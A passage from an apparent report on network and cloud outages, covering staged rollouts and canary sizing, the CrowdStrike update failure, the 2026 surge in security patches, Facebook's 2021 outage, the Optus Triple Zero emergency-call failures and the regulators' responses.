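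Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the fix is to be faulty and how likely an attack is. Suppose 1% of fixes are faulty, and that a faulty fix would cause a national outage if engineers applied it everywhere at once. Starting with one region reduces the expected damage from 1% of a national outage to 0.145%, a reduction of 0.855 percentage points. Suppose also that a successful attack disables one region and does 5% as much damage as a national outage. The attack risk over the 190 extra region-days then cancels the reduction if the chance of a successful attack is about 0.09% per region per day, or one in 1,100. If attackers are already using the flaw, the risk could easily be higher than that, and the faster repair is better, but the slower repair is usually safer when the flaw is difficult to exploit.

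Many operators therefore keep a faster route for emergency changes. The security setting that caused Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 went out by such a route. A route that can deliver a fix to every region can also spread a mistake that widely, so each use raises the fraction of faults that escape containment. After a month like "Black October", an operator could end up sending most of its changes by the emergency route.

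## Staged rollouts and what they miss

For changes that can wait, operators use a staged rollout instead of the emergency route. Engineers apply the change to a small part of the system first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong. Maintenance is frequent and seldom causes trouble, so operators need a way to find the rare bad change before it affects many customers.

Suppose an operator wants to put new software on 10,000 mobile base stations. Engineers first install it on 100 of them, called the canary, and wait a day to cover both busy and quiet hours. Monitoring software compares crashes, dropped calls and memory use on the canary with those on stations still running the old version. Without that comparison, an ordinary evening rise in dropped calls could look like a fault. If a measure exceeds a preset limit, the system halts the rollout and restores the old version. Otherwise it extends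 the rollout to 1,000 stations, then 5,000, then all of them, waiting after each wave.

The halt is automatic because people tend to explain bad signs away, as engineers did with the alerts at Optus in September 2025. But the limits that trigger it are hard to set. If the operator watches 20 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any wave, 18% of waves will stop because of a false alarm. Over four waves, the chance of at least one false halt is 55%. Engineers who see too many false halts will loosen the limits or start overriding them.

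Monitoring also has to cover the service that might break. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that chief executive Stephen Rue said the company's telemetry had shown nothing abnormal after the change, though Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls. But TelSoc reports that the checks had shown a rise in failed calls.

Rollback can also fail. A crashed device may be unable to receive the old version, and the new software may have converted a database into a format the old software cannot read.

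### Checks before the canary

A laboratory test should catch any fault that appears on every device, so it doesn't reach the canary's customers. Software can also compute the effects of a new configuration before anyone applies it. It reads the configuration files of all the routers, simulates the messages they would exchange and works out each router's resulting forwarding table. Engineers then test the result against invariants, statements that must always hold, such as "no core router receives more than 20,000 routes". A check like this could have caught the deleted filter at Rogers if the simulation had included routes from the rest of the Internet.

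Bilal and colleagues point out that even when the final configuration is safe, engineers have to reach it without breaking the network along the way. Suppose router A has been changed and now sends certain traffic to router B, but B has not been changed yet and sends the same traffic to A. The packets circulate between them until B is changed too, even though both the old and new configurations work.

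These programs compute what the equipment should do, so they miss bugs in the equipment's own software. They also depend on an accurate model. After its October 2025 outage, AWS built a formal model of the failed system, a mathematical description that a computer can check for every possible order of events. Hochstein recounts in *Verizon outage report predictions* (2026) that the model showed the race condition was not in the original design. Later changes had introduced it, so a check of the original design would not have found it. AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to check that the model matched the code, which may make it easier to keep such models up to date.

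### How large a canary has to be

A canary reveals a fault only if at least one of its devices shows it. Suppose the fault shows on a fraction p of all devices, and engineers choose n canary devices at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of looking healthy, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault shows on 1 device in 1,000, a canary group of n devices has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of revealing it. That chance is 63% with 1,000 devices and reaches 95% with about 3,000.

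| Fault shows on | 10 canary devices | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 device in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that healthy devices never fail. Suppose 1 device in 500 crashes during the waiting period without the fault. In a canary of 1,000, that means about two ordinary crashes, and the fault adds one more. Three crashes would be weak evidence of a fault, since chance alone produces three or more about a third of the time. With 18,000 devices, engineers would expect 36 ordinary crashes, give or take about six, and the fault would add 18, which is enough to notice.

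Phone companies can find 18,000 phones for a trial, but they have far fewer core routers. Optus had about 90 of the provider edge routers that failed in 2023. If a fault shows up on one router in ten, a trial on nine of them would have only a 61% chance of revealing it.

Missing a rare fault is often tolerable. A fault in 1 phone in 10,000 affects about 1,000 of an operator's 10 million customers. But a fault that can stop a whole country may leave every device healthy until some condition arises, then disable nearly all of them. For such a fault, each device's probability of failure is zero while engineers watch the canary group (the first devices to get the update) and close to one later, so enlarging that group would not expose the fault.

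### Fifteen successful upgrades

When Nokia began the fatal firewall upgrade for Optus, it had completed 15 of the 18 in the programme without a failure. The same arithmetic shows how little this proved. If each upgrade fails with probability p, the chance of 15 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record does not make implausible:

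p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

The true rate was probably lower, and engineers had other reasons to think so, such as experience with similar upgrades elsewhere. But the record alone could not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in five. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes, which here gives 20%. Lowering it to 1% would have required 299 successes in a row, and the programme had only 18 firewalls.

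Even the 18% figure assumes that the upgrades were alike. Only six of the earlier ones involved the same type of firewall, and six successes give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. None of those six included locking the gateway, the step that blocked the emergency calls, and the programme had no record of how that step performed.

Rogers made a similar inference when it lowered its risk rating after earlier phases succeeded. Operators would do better to keep the record by step instead of by project. An upgrade with an untried step would then count as a first attempt and get the scrutiny and waiting period of a canary, even if it comes sixteenth on the schedule.

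### Faults a canary cannot show

Some faults take longer to appear than the rollout takes to finish. Suppose new software slowly leaks memory and crashes a router after ten days. An operator that completes its rollout in five days will have the software on every router before the first one fails. Engineers can catch this fault by watching for rising memory use, but they cannot watch for a trigger they do not know about. Google's faulty quota code went through a careful regional rollout, and the record that crashed it arrived two weeks later. At Telstra, nine months passed between connecting the Melbourne server to its GPS card and the restart that produced the wrong date.

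Other faults appear only at scale. Suppose a software update makes each phone register again, and the network can handle a hypothetical 10,000 registrations per second. A canary of 1% of AT&T's 125 million devices would take about two minutes to register again, but the whole network would take about three and a half hours. Engineers can anticipate some of these faults by measuring load as well as failures. If 1% of devices use 2% of a central database's capacity, the full rollout will need twice that capacity.

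Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights have lost power, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but during a large one the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent requests faster than anyone could answer them. As Hochstein understands it, the requests go to human staff, and a company cannot quickly add more staff. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars.

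Sites can also differ from the canary. Operators prefer to start at a small, quiet site, where a failure does little harm, but that site has less traffic than others and may have newer equipment. In Google's June 2025 outage, small regions recovered easily while one of the largest overloaded its own database. Because equipment can also differ between sites, a canary should include every important combination of it. Three router models, four software versions and two kinds of link make 24 combinations, and a faulty line like the one in El Dorado would add more.

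Some central components cannot be changed in stages. If a routing protocol copies a route to every router, as happened at KT, the operator cannot try that route on 1% of them first. Engineers can sometimes test a new version of a shared database by running it beside the old one, sending it copies of real requests and comparing the answers before any customer depends on it.

Expiring certificates are an extreme case, because the change that triggers the failure is the passing of time. Hochstein argues that nobody can stage this change, since the date arrives for every user at once. That is true when all machines share one certificate, as in the Ericsson software that failed in 2018. But an operator that issues separate certificates to its machines can give them different expiry dates, so that it learns of the problem when the first certificate expires, before the rest do.

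Finally, a change may skip the stages because somebody has classified it as routine. At Optus, according to Surfing Complexity, an inventory listed the firewall as "low risk" and staff rated its upgrade both "urgent" and "no impact". Companies also classify whole categories of changes as routine in advance, often by treating them as data instead of software.

### The twenty-first field at CrowdStrike

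CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows machines around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million at the time.

Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions go through long internal testing and Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, the company sends out "Rapid Response Content", a set of detection rules that the existing sensor reads. CrowdStrike says this content is "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

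Each rule is a filled-in template. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange messages. The template defined 21 fields for a rule to examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the twenty-first field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor did not need to read the missing value.

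| Check | Why it did not reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | Every test rule had a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | The test rule was built to match any value |
| Earlier live updates | Their rules also had wildcards there |
| Automatic validation on 19 July | The validator assumed the sensor would supply 21 values |

According to Kepner-Tregoe, a consultancy, the first of the earlier live updates went out on 5 March and three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All four went out without trouble. By the formula used for Optus, four successes give an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, and none of the four updates had used the last field anyway.

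One of the new rules on 19 July used the twenty-first field. The validator compared the rule with the template's definition, found 21 fields in both and approved it. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The validator and the rule were both based on the wrong assumption that the sensor would have 21 values, so the validator was not an independent check on the rule.

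CrowdStrike did not stage these rules. A very small canary group would have been enough to reveal the fault, because the sensor applied the new rules the next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, and the crash did not require rare conditions. Even if each machine had only a 50% chance of crashing before the wider release, a group of ten would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix many of the affected machines, which crashed whenever they restarted until technicians deleted the update file by hand. On 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

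CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch and added several safeguards. The software that builds the sensor now counts the fields, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike now tests each new rule separately, rather than only the first rule for a template, and its tests put a non-wildcard value in every field. New rules go to a canary group and then to successively wider groups, with a wait after each. Customers can also choose where and when they receive new rules.

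CrowdStrike's claim that this failure can no longer happen is credible for the missing twenty-first value. Staging is more valuable than that fix because it does not depend on anyone predicting the next mistake. It would have caught this one without any change to the other checks.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

CrowdStrike had a reason to release updates quickly, since a rule that recognises a new attack is of little use if it arrives after the attack. In 2026 the pressure to release quickly also grew for ordinary software fixes. A year earlier, Microsoft had been fixing about 100 security flaws a month. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) counts more than 630 in July and nearly 1,000 in September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports more than 1,400 in October and 1,093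 in November. The numbers rose mainly because AI models have become very good at finding flaws. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported that these models were finding new problems in code its staff had already studied closely.

Most of these flaws had been there for years. Publishing a fix makes the danger more urgent because attackers can study the update, work out what it repaired and attack anyone who has not installed it, as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Are you ready for the patch wave* explains. AI has also made that work faster.

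Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May of a coming "patch wave" that would require organisations to update quickly, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* reports that the agency advises them to "update by default", with automatic updates where possible, and to respond immediately when attackers are already using a critical flaw.

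The number of fixes also makes staging less effective. If a rollout takes 14 days and an urgent fix arrives every two days, seven rollouts are in progress at any time, and engineers who see a canary fail have to work out which of the seven caused it. Combining the fixes in one release makes that release more likely to contain a faulty one. If 1 fix in 1,000 is faulty, a release of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one faulty fix, and a release the size of Microsoft's in November has about a two-thirds chance. The risk to any single machine is lower, because no machine uses every product in the release. But if a combined update fails, rolling it back may remove hundreds of good fixes along with the bad one.

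Nobody outside Microsoft knows the real rate of faulty fixes. In June, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro asked how many of Microsoft's fixes AI had helped write or test, and what defects they might contain. Microsoft was not providing answers, according to Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day*. Runtime's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) notes that it is hard to work through so many updates without taking down critical applications.

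The best argument for keeping slow rollouts is that attackers exploit very few of the flaws. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that the American government had listed as exploited only 217 of some 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, or about 1 in 440. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but only 21 exploited ones, down from 23. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was making "larger haystacks" without finding more of the flaws that attackers exploit.

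These figures support sorting fixes by urgency, but they do not show that waiting is safe. The lists include only attacks that somebody noticed, and the number may be low partly because many organisations install fixes quickly.

Sorting by urgency also suits network operators least, because the fixes they most need to install quickly are often for equipment where a faulty fix would do the most damage. Goettl says that 44% of the year's exploited flaws were in edge devices and in tools for IT management or remote access, which face the Internet and have privileged access. In an operator's network, the equivalent machines connect or control many others.

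For such equipment, shortening the waits is better than abandoning the canary. Running the change on a few machines for an hour would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty rule, and probably the security setting that caused Cloudflare's outage in December 2025. An hour-long canary would miss slow faults like the memory leak, but it would add only an hour of exposure, compared with 20 days for a rollout that repairs one region a day. If the vulnerable function is not essential, the operator can also block outside access to it until the fix has reached every site.

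## Why repair and emergency calls fail at the same time

When a faulty change gets past the canary, engineers must be able to reach the broken equipment, and until they repair it, people need another way to call an ambulance. The fault that takes down the network can also prevent both the repair and the emergency calls. On 4 October 2021, Facebook disabled many of its own repair tools along with its services. On 18 September 2025, Optus blocked emergency calls in several states and territories, and few of the callers' phones switched to another operator.

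### The day Facebook disconnected itself

Facebook, now called Meta, links its data centres through a private backbone of fibre and routers. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity, and it disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool.

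Software then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers are in its smaller sites around the world. A site that can't reach the data centres withdraws its own BGP routes so that users go to a healthier site. This makes sense when a single site has a bad connection, but that day every site lost the data centres at once, so they all withdrew their routes, much as 90 Optus routers would disconnect themselves two years later. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the Internet couldn't find them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

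Facebook (2021) reports that engineers could not reach its data centres over the usual network, and that the loss of DNS disabled many of the internal tools for investigating outages. Its out-of-band network, a second set of connections for use when the first fails, was also down, but Facebook's account does not explain why.

Engineers therefore had to travel to the data centres. Facebook designed the buildings and routers to resist intruders, so the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to alter even with physical access. Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* reports that the card key system had also stopped working. Facebook considered slower recovery from a rare event an acceptable tradeoff for better daily security. This is reasonable, but recovery would have been much faster if the out-of-band network had worked.

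Restarting was also risky. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. In Data Center Frontier's *Facebook*, Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, warns that suddenly reversing that drop could have endangered everything from electrical systems to caches. Caches reduce the load on databases by keeping copies of popular data in fast memory. If caches normally answer 95% of requests but are empty after a restart, the databases receive every request instead of 5% of them, which is 20 times their usual load. AT&T's registration surge was a similar problem.

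For years, Facebook had run "storm" drills in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, so its engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually. Services returned without a second collapse. But no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so the engineers had not practised dealing with the loss of access that came before the restart.

Meta has since made its drills harder. At @Scale (2023), a conference series the company runs, its engineers described restarting a region in a fixed order, with the control software first, then the services, then the caches. They also required the control software to ignore the signals it sends to the machines it manages. Otherwise, an order to shut down a region could also stop the program meant to restart it. Meta (2026) describes drills for sudden power loss, whereas its older plans worked best with at least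 a few hours' notice.

### A way in that does not need the main network

Engineers need a management network most when the main network is down, so its average reliability can be misleading. Suppose each network is down 0.1% of the time and the common-cause fraction β is 0.1. The management network works 99.9% of the time, but it fails in about 10% of the main network's outages. Engineers who check it only when the main network is working will see the 99.9% reliability and may never discover the 10% failure rate.

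A management network with its own cables can still depend on the main network. An engineer using it may need the company's DNS to find a router and the company's central login service to access it. The cables may also end at a building whose doors depend on the main network. At Rogers the dependence was more direct, because the management network ran over the IP core that failed.

An operator can remove many of these dependencies cheaply by keeping a local list of router addresses, a login that works offline and a connection through another company. It can find dependencies it has missed by cutting a test site off from the main network and asking engineers to repair something there. The main drawback of separate access is that it gives attackers another way in, so it needs its own strong protection, which must not depend on the main network either.

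Repair software can have the same weakness as repair connections. An engineering account from @Scale (2026) describes a faulty change that stopped a scheduler, the program that starts other programs on a cluster of machines. Engineers had a tool that could start a program without a working scheduler. They found the machines that had been running the scheduler and launched a temporary copy with the faulty code switched off. The copy restarted the affected programs, and engineers could then reverse the original change in the usual way. They later removed a circular dependency that the incident had exposed.

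### Fourteen hours at Optus

The Optus outage began with a gateway at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia. According to Optus's timeline, as reported by Information Age, Nokia applied a "soft lock" at 12:17 a.m., which stopped new calls but let existing ones continue. The first emergency call failed a minute later. At 2:10 a.m. a "hard lock" ended any calls still in progress.

TelSoc reports that staff had split the work over two nights, locking the gateway on the first and planning to upgrade the firewall on the second. If they had done everything in one night, the gateway would have been out of service for only about six hours. Because they split the work, the lock would probably have lasted into the second night if nobody had noticed the failures.

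Ordinary calls failed only briefly, because a phone that could not use the locked gateway registered with a second one and stayed there. An emergency call needs a new registration every time, so each emergency caller had to get past the locked gateway again. Emergency calls could therefore fail on phones that could still make ordinary calls.

Five customers reported the problem to Optus's call centre. Staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and they passed none of the reports on. Optus began testing emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it in the early afternoon. Nokia unlocked the gateway at 2:31 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first lock.

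Kerry Schott's review found that 455 of the 605 affected callers did not get through. Optus began checking on callers at 8:34 p.m., six hours after service returned, and learned of two deaths within half an hour. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths (Information Age), but the review linked it to two (RNZ, 2025). Published accounts don't establish whether an ambulance would have saved either person.

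### How a phone finds another operator

Australian operators have to carry emergency calls from one another's customers. A phone "camps on" to another operator's network when it uses that network for an emergency call. If the phone receives no signal from its own operator, it can look for another network at once. Switching is harder when its own operator's tower is still transmitting but the network can't complete the call, because the phone tries that network first.

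Only 66 of the 605 callers (11%) reached Triple Zero through Telstra or TPG, and another 84 got through on a different path inside Optus. Optus then tested phones in a laboratory, and EFTM (2025) quotes the review's early results.

| Phones | Optus refused the call within 10 seconds | Optus did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Tried a second address and got through | Began looking for a 3G network after 10 to 12 seconds; some reached another operator, while others kept searching |
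| Samsung | Tried a second address and also looked for 3G | Did the same |

A quick refusal was better than silence, at least on the Apple phones, because it made them try something else. Searching for 3G wasted time because Australian operators had closed their 3G networks in 2024. EFTM argues that phones should stop looking for 3G altogether, but they may still need it in countries that have kept it. It would be better for phones to skip 3G only where no 3G network exists.

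Calls that needed the longer search often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect, and callers heard nothing in the meantime. Many people would assume the call had failed and hang up. Redialling starts the search again, so if a phone needs 50 seconds, a caller who redials every 30 seconds will never get through. In August 2026 the government and the operators began telling people to stay on the line for up to a minute, according to iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers...* The advice is sound, but people have to remember it in an emergency, whereas a message played by the phone would reach them when they needed it.

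These searches vary between phone models because much of the software for emergency calling is now in the phone. Older networks handled more of the work themselves, according to the *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026) by the Triple Zero Custodian, the government office that oversees the emergency number. Today a software update to a phone or a change to a network setting can affect whether an emergency call connects.

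### What the 10-second timer did

Optus had made one such change to its emergency inactivity timer, which controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that other Australian networks used settings between 150 and 600 seconds. Some Google Pixel 6A phones could not reach Triple Zero after a failed call, so Optus had cut its timer from 600 seconds to 10 to let them retry sooner. Google's remedy was an upgrade to Android 13, but Optus shortened the timer as well.

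The Schott review called the timer the only significant difference between Optus and other Australian networks in how they handled emergency calls. The timer, a precaution for one model of phone, may have ended some call attempts before phones could reach another operator, which could take 40 to 60 seconds. If so, it made the fallback less reliable for many other models.

The evidence that the 10-second setting caused the failures is circumstantial. The laboratory tests that iTnews describes used that setting, and they would have to be repeated with a longer one to show that it was the cause. A longer setting also doesn't guarantee that emergency calls will connect. Telstra used one, yet 604 emergency calls failed in its July 2026 outage, although the fault there was very different. Optus has gone back to 600 seconds, which makes its network more like the others but doesn't remove the long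 silence.

### When a network half works

Phones had already stayed connected to a failing Optus network during its national outage in 2023. Australia's Minister for Communications said some emergency calls failed mainly because 3G towers kept transmitting. The towers should have "wilted", or switched off their signal so that phones would look for another operator.

*Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, explains that since November 2025 a base station must wilt, or stop transmitting, if it loses all connection to its core network and can't carry emergency calls. This rule addresses the 2023 failure but would not have helped in September 2025, when the towers were still connected and ordinary calls worked. Switching them off would have moved emergency calls to Telstra and TPG, but it would also have cut off ordinary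 service across a large area. In such a partial failure, an operator could do less harm by making the network refuse emergency calls immediately when it can't complete them. ACMA's rules also require operators to test camping on, in which a phone uses another operator's network for an emergency call, and to prevent their equipment from obstructing it.

Faults in phones can stay hidden for years because few people need the fallback. On 24 September 2025, six days after the Optus outage, a TPG customer's Samsung phone in Wentworth Falls, New South Wales, failed to reach Triple Zero although the network was working. The Triple Zero Custodian's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) traces the failure to outdated software on the phone.

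The investigation of that one call found that some older Samsung models might not reach Triple Zero through Vodafone's network, which TPG runs, if both Telstra and Optus were unavailable. Software could not fix about 49,000 of these phones, so operators had to block them. The Triple Zero Custodian (2026) has arranged for the University of Technology Sydney to test phones within and across networks twice a year.

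Emergency calls can also fail on a large scale when operators have no working arrangement to help one another. The Australian Parliament's *Risk and resiliency* describes a July 2022 outage at KDDI in Japan that lasted up to 61 hours and left about 30 million people unable to reach emergency numbers. In Canada, Rogers and 13 other companies signed an emergency roaming agreement two months after Rogers' outage.

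### Alarms that count completed calls

Optus's national totals could hardly have revealed the failure, even though 75% of callers affected by the locked gateway could not get through. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 23,000 in an average 14 hours. The 455 callers who never got through would be about 2% of that number, easily mistaken for ordinary variation. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that the 66 callers who had switched networks did not stand out to staff at Telstra, which answers the country's emergency calls.

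An alarm for each gateway would have been much more sensitive. Suppose 1% of emergency calls normally fail, and an alarm sounds when three different callers in a row can't get through. If failures are independent, any three callers in a row have a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off falsely. With 75% of callers failing, the alarm would sound after five or six callers on average. The 605 callers at Optus averaged about 43 an hour, so the alarm would have sounded after about eight minutes, though it would have taken longer at night.

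Such an alarm would need better records than Optus had. After the outage, Nokia searched the gateway's data and found no failed emergency calls, because the calls had never reached the part of the core that normally produces the records. Optus first told the government that 10 calls might have failed, then found 100 affected customers, and later raised the number above 600 before settling on 455. An alarm that counted failures in the usual records would not have gone off that day. A better alarm would compare call attempts from phones with the calls that emergency staff answer.

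Test calls avoid the problem of missing records. An operator can put a phone in each region and have it place emergency calls automatically. If 20 phones each called every five minutes, they would make 5,760 calls a day, far too many for emergency staff to answer, so an automated system must answer them. The tests must still follow the same route as real emergency calls, because an ordinary test call would have worked during the Optus failure. The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure* reports that Optus has since expanded its automated call testing and created a team to monitor emergency calls constantly.

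### Whether automation erodes the skill to repair

Engineers also need practice in acting on an alarm. Schott found an Optus crisis manual of more than 40 pages and doubted that anyone would read it in a crisis. Schott's review instead favoured a small, trained team that can adapt as events unfold. Lorin Hochstein, who disliked most of the review, praised this part. In October 2025, Australia's government held a simulated outage with more than 130 participants from operators, emergency services and government. The exercise tested how well they worked together, not whether engineers could repair a network by hand.

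A common objection to automation is that it takes away everyday practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation handles the easy cases, from which people would have learned, and leaves them the hard ones. In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein makes the related argument that people find it harder to reason about a system as it becomes more complex. This does little harm while the system is healthy, but it makes matters worse when the system enters a state the automation can't handle.

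The evidence from other professions is mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

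Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for network engineers, and the major outages offer little evidence that lost skill caused the delays. Facebook's engineers lacked access. At Optus, the repair took minutes once somebody understood the problem. AWS's engineers corrected their address records by hand in October 2025 after the automation stopped working. But most of these engineers probably learned their jobs when networks needed more manual work, and their successors may not have the same experience.

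Large manual repairs are also too rare for engineers to learn much from them. If a team of 20 engineers faces one a year and takes turns leading, each engineer leads one every 20 years. Drills can provide the missing practice, but switching off automation on a live network may cause an outage, so it is safer to start in a laboratory or at a single small site. Casner's results suggest that engineers should spend less drill time typing commands and more working out what has failed without their usual dashboards.

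## What regulators found and required

After the large outages, regulators tightened the rules for handling the consequences of an outage, such as reporting it and carrying emergency calls. They mostly issued advice on engineering, so drills, separate management networks and staged rollouts are mostly voluntary. In the table, ACMA is Australia's communications regulator and the CRTC is Canada's.

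| Outage | Investigator | What came out | Main fault named | Penalty | Binding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT, October 2021 | Science ministry | Findings, four days later | Poor supervision and no barrier to bad routes | No fine with the findings | Compensation after two hours, under revised customer terms |
| Rogers, July 2022 | Xona Partners for the CRTC | Full study, November 2024 | No route limits and a risk rating that was too low | No fine | Notify the CRTC of major outages within two hours |
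| BT, June 2023 | Ofcom | Decision, July 2024 | Poor preparation for a failure | £17.5 million | Existing duties on resilience and emergency access |
| Optus, November 2023 | ACMA and the Senate | Senate report, September 2024; ACMA penalty, November 2024 | Failed emergency calls and missed welfare checks | Over A$12 million | Keep customers informed; switch off towers cut off from the core |
| AT&T, February 2024 | FCC | Report, July 2024 | Missing reviews, tests and containment | Referred to enforcement staff; outcome unclear | Existing 911 and reporting rules |
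| Optus, September 2025 | Kerry Schott for Optus, ACMA and the Senate | Review, December 2025; Senate report, September 2026 | Carelessness and poor adherence to procedure | Court case began in July 2026 | Give ACMA details of testing before changes |
| Verizon, January 2026 | FCC | Request for comments | None yet | None known | Existing 911 and reporting rules |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Technology Audit Partners for Telstra, ACMA and the Senate | Outside findings, within two months | Failure to treat time as a critical function | ACMA still investigating in September | Existing emergency-call duties |

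Xona Partners' full public study of the Rogers outage came out 28 months after the event. Rogers had already chosen its remedies by then, so Xona was mostly evaluating those choices. Optus and Telstra commissioned the most detailed investigations of their own failures. Both sets of findings were harsh, but companies usually set the scope of the investigations they commission.

### Fines for failed emergency calls

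The fines in these cases were for failures in emergency calling, not for the loss of ordinary service. According to ACMA, Australian operators have a legal duty to get every emergency call through, at any hour. Operators have no similar duty for ordinary calls, such as those to a relative or a bank.

Optus's penalty for its 2023 outage reflected a small fraction of the harm. The New Daily's *Optus cops $12m triple-zero fine over outage* (2024) reports that ACMA found that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number and that Optus failed to check on 369 people afterwards. Davis (2024), in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*, reports about 2,700 failed calls, compared with 228 in the first estimate. The other ten million or so subscribers who lost service didn't count towards the penalty.

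ACMA took Optus to court over the 2025 outage. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus breached two obligations on a total of 1,005 occasions. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, so Optus could in theory owe A$251 million. Any penalty is likely to be much lower, because Australian courts usually consider whether many breaches came from one course of conduct. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said one reason for the case was that another major failure had occurred so soon after 2023. Optus (2026) replied that it was reviewing the claims.

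In early September, ACMA was still investigating Telstra's July outage, for which SBS News' *Revealed* (2026) puts the possible fines at up to A$30 million. ACMA had already fined Telstra A$3 million in December 2024 for 473 breaches during a 90-minute disruption at its emergency call centre.

Avoiding fines of this size would not justify much spending on engineering. Suppose an operator has one national outage every ten years and is fined A$12 million each time, or A$1.2 million a year on average. A safeguard that costs A$250 million and lasts 20 years costs A$12.5 million a year. Even if it prevented every outage, each fine would have to exceed A$125 million for avoided fines alone to cover the safeguard's cost. The assumed cost is not extreme, since Rogers estimated that separating its mobile and fixed cores would cost about C$250 million.

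Compensation and lost customers also give operators reason to avoid outages. Rogers credited its customers with five days of service, worth about C$150 million, although the CRTC had not fined it. KT compensated small businesses for ten days of charges and other customers for 15 hours. Losing customers can cost even more. But these losses depend on how angry customers are and how easily they can leave, so an operator with few competitors in a region risks losing less.

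### BT and the single emergency platform

In the United Kingdom, BT answers emergency calls from every telephone network and connects each caller to the police, fire or ambulance service. On 25 June 2023, BT's emergency call service failed for ten and a half hours. According to Ofcom's decision, nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers were unsuccessful.

An error in a configuration file on a server caused the failure. Call handlers' computers restarted as soon as they received a call, and callers were cut off during the transfer to an emergency service or returned to the queue. BT's engineers could not find the cause, so after about an hour they tried to move the service to a backup platform. The first attempt failed because the instructions were poor and the team didn't know the process, and this turned a partial failure into a complete one. The second attempt succeeded at 8:50 a.m.,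 but the backup platform struggled to handle the number of calls, and normal service did not return until 4:56 p.m.

Switching to another mobile network would not have helped these callers, because every network delivered its emergency calls to BT. Telstra has the same role in Australia. In September 2026 a Senate committee recommended that the government consider giving that role to a public authority, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. A change of owner might bring more investment, but a public authority with a single platform would still have a single point of failure, as BT did.

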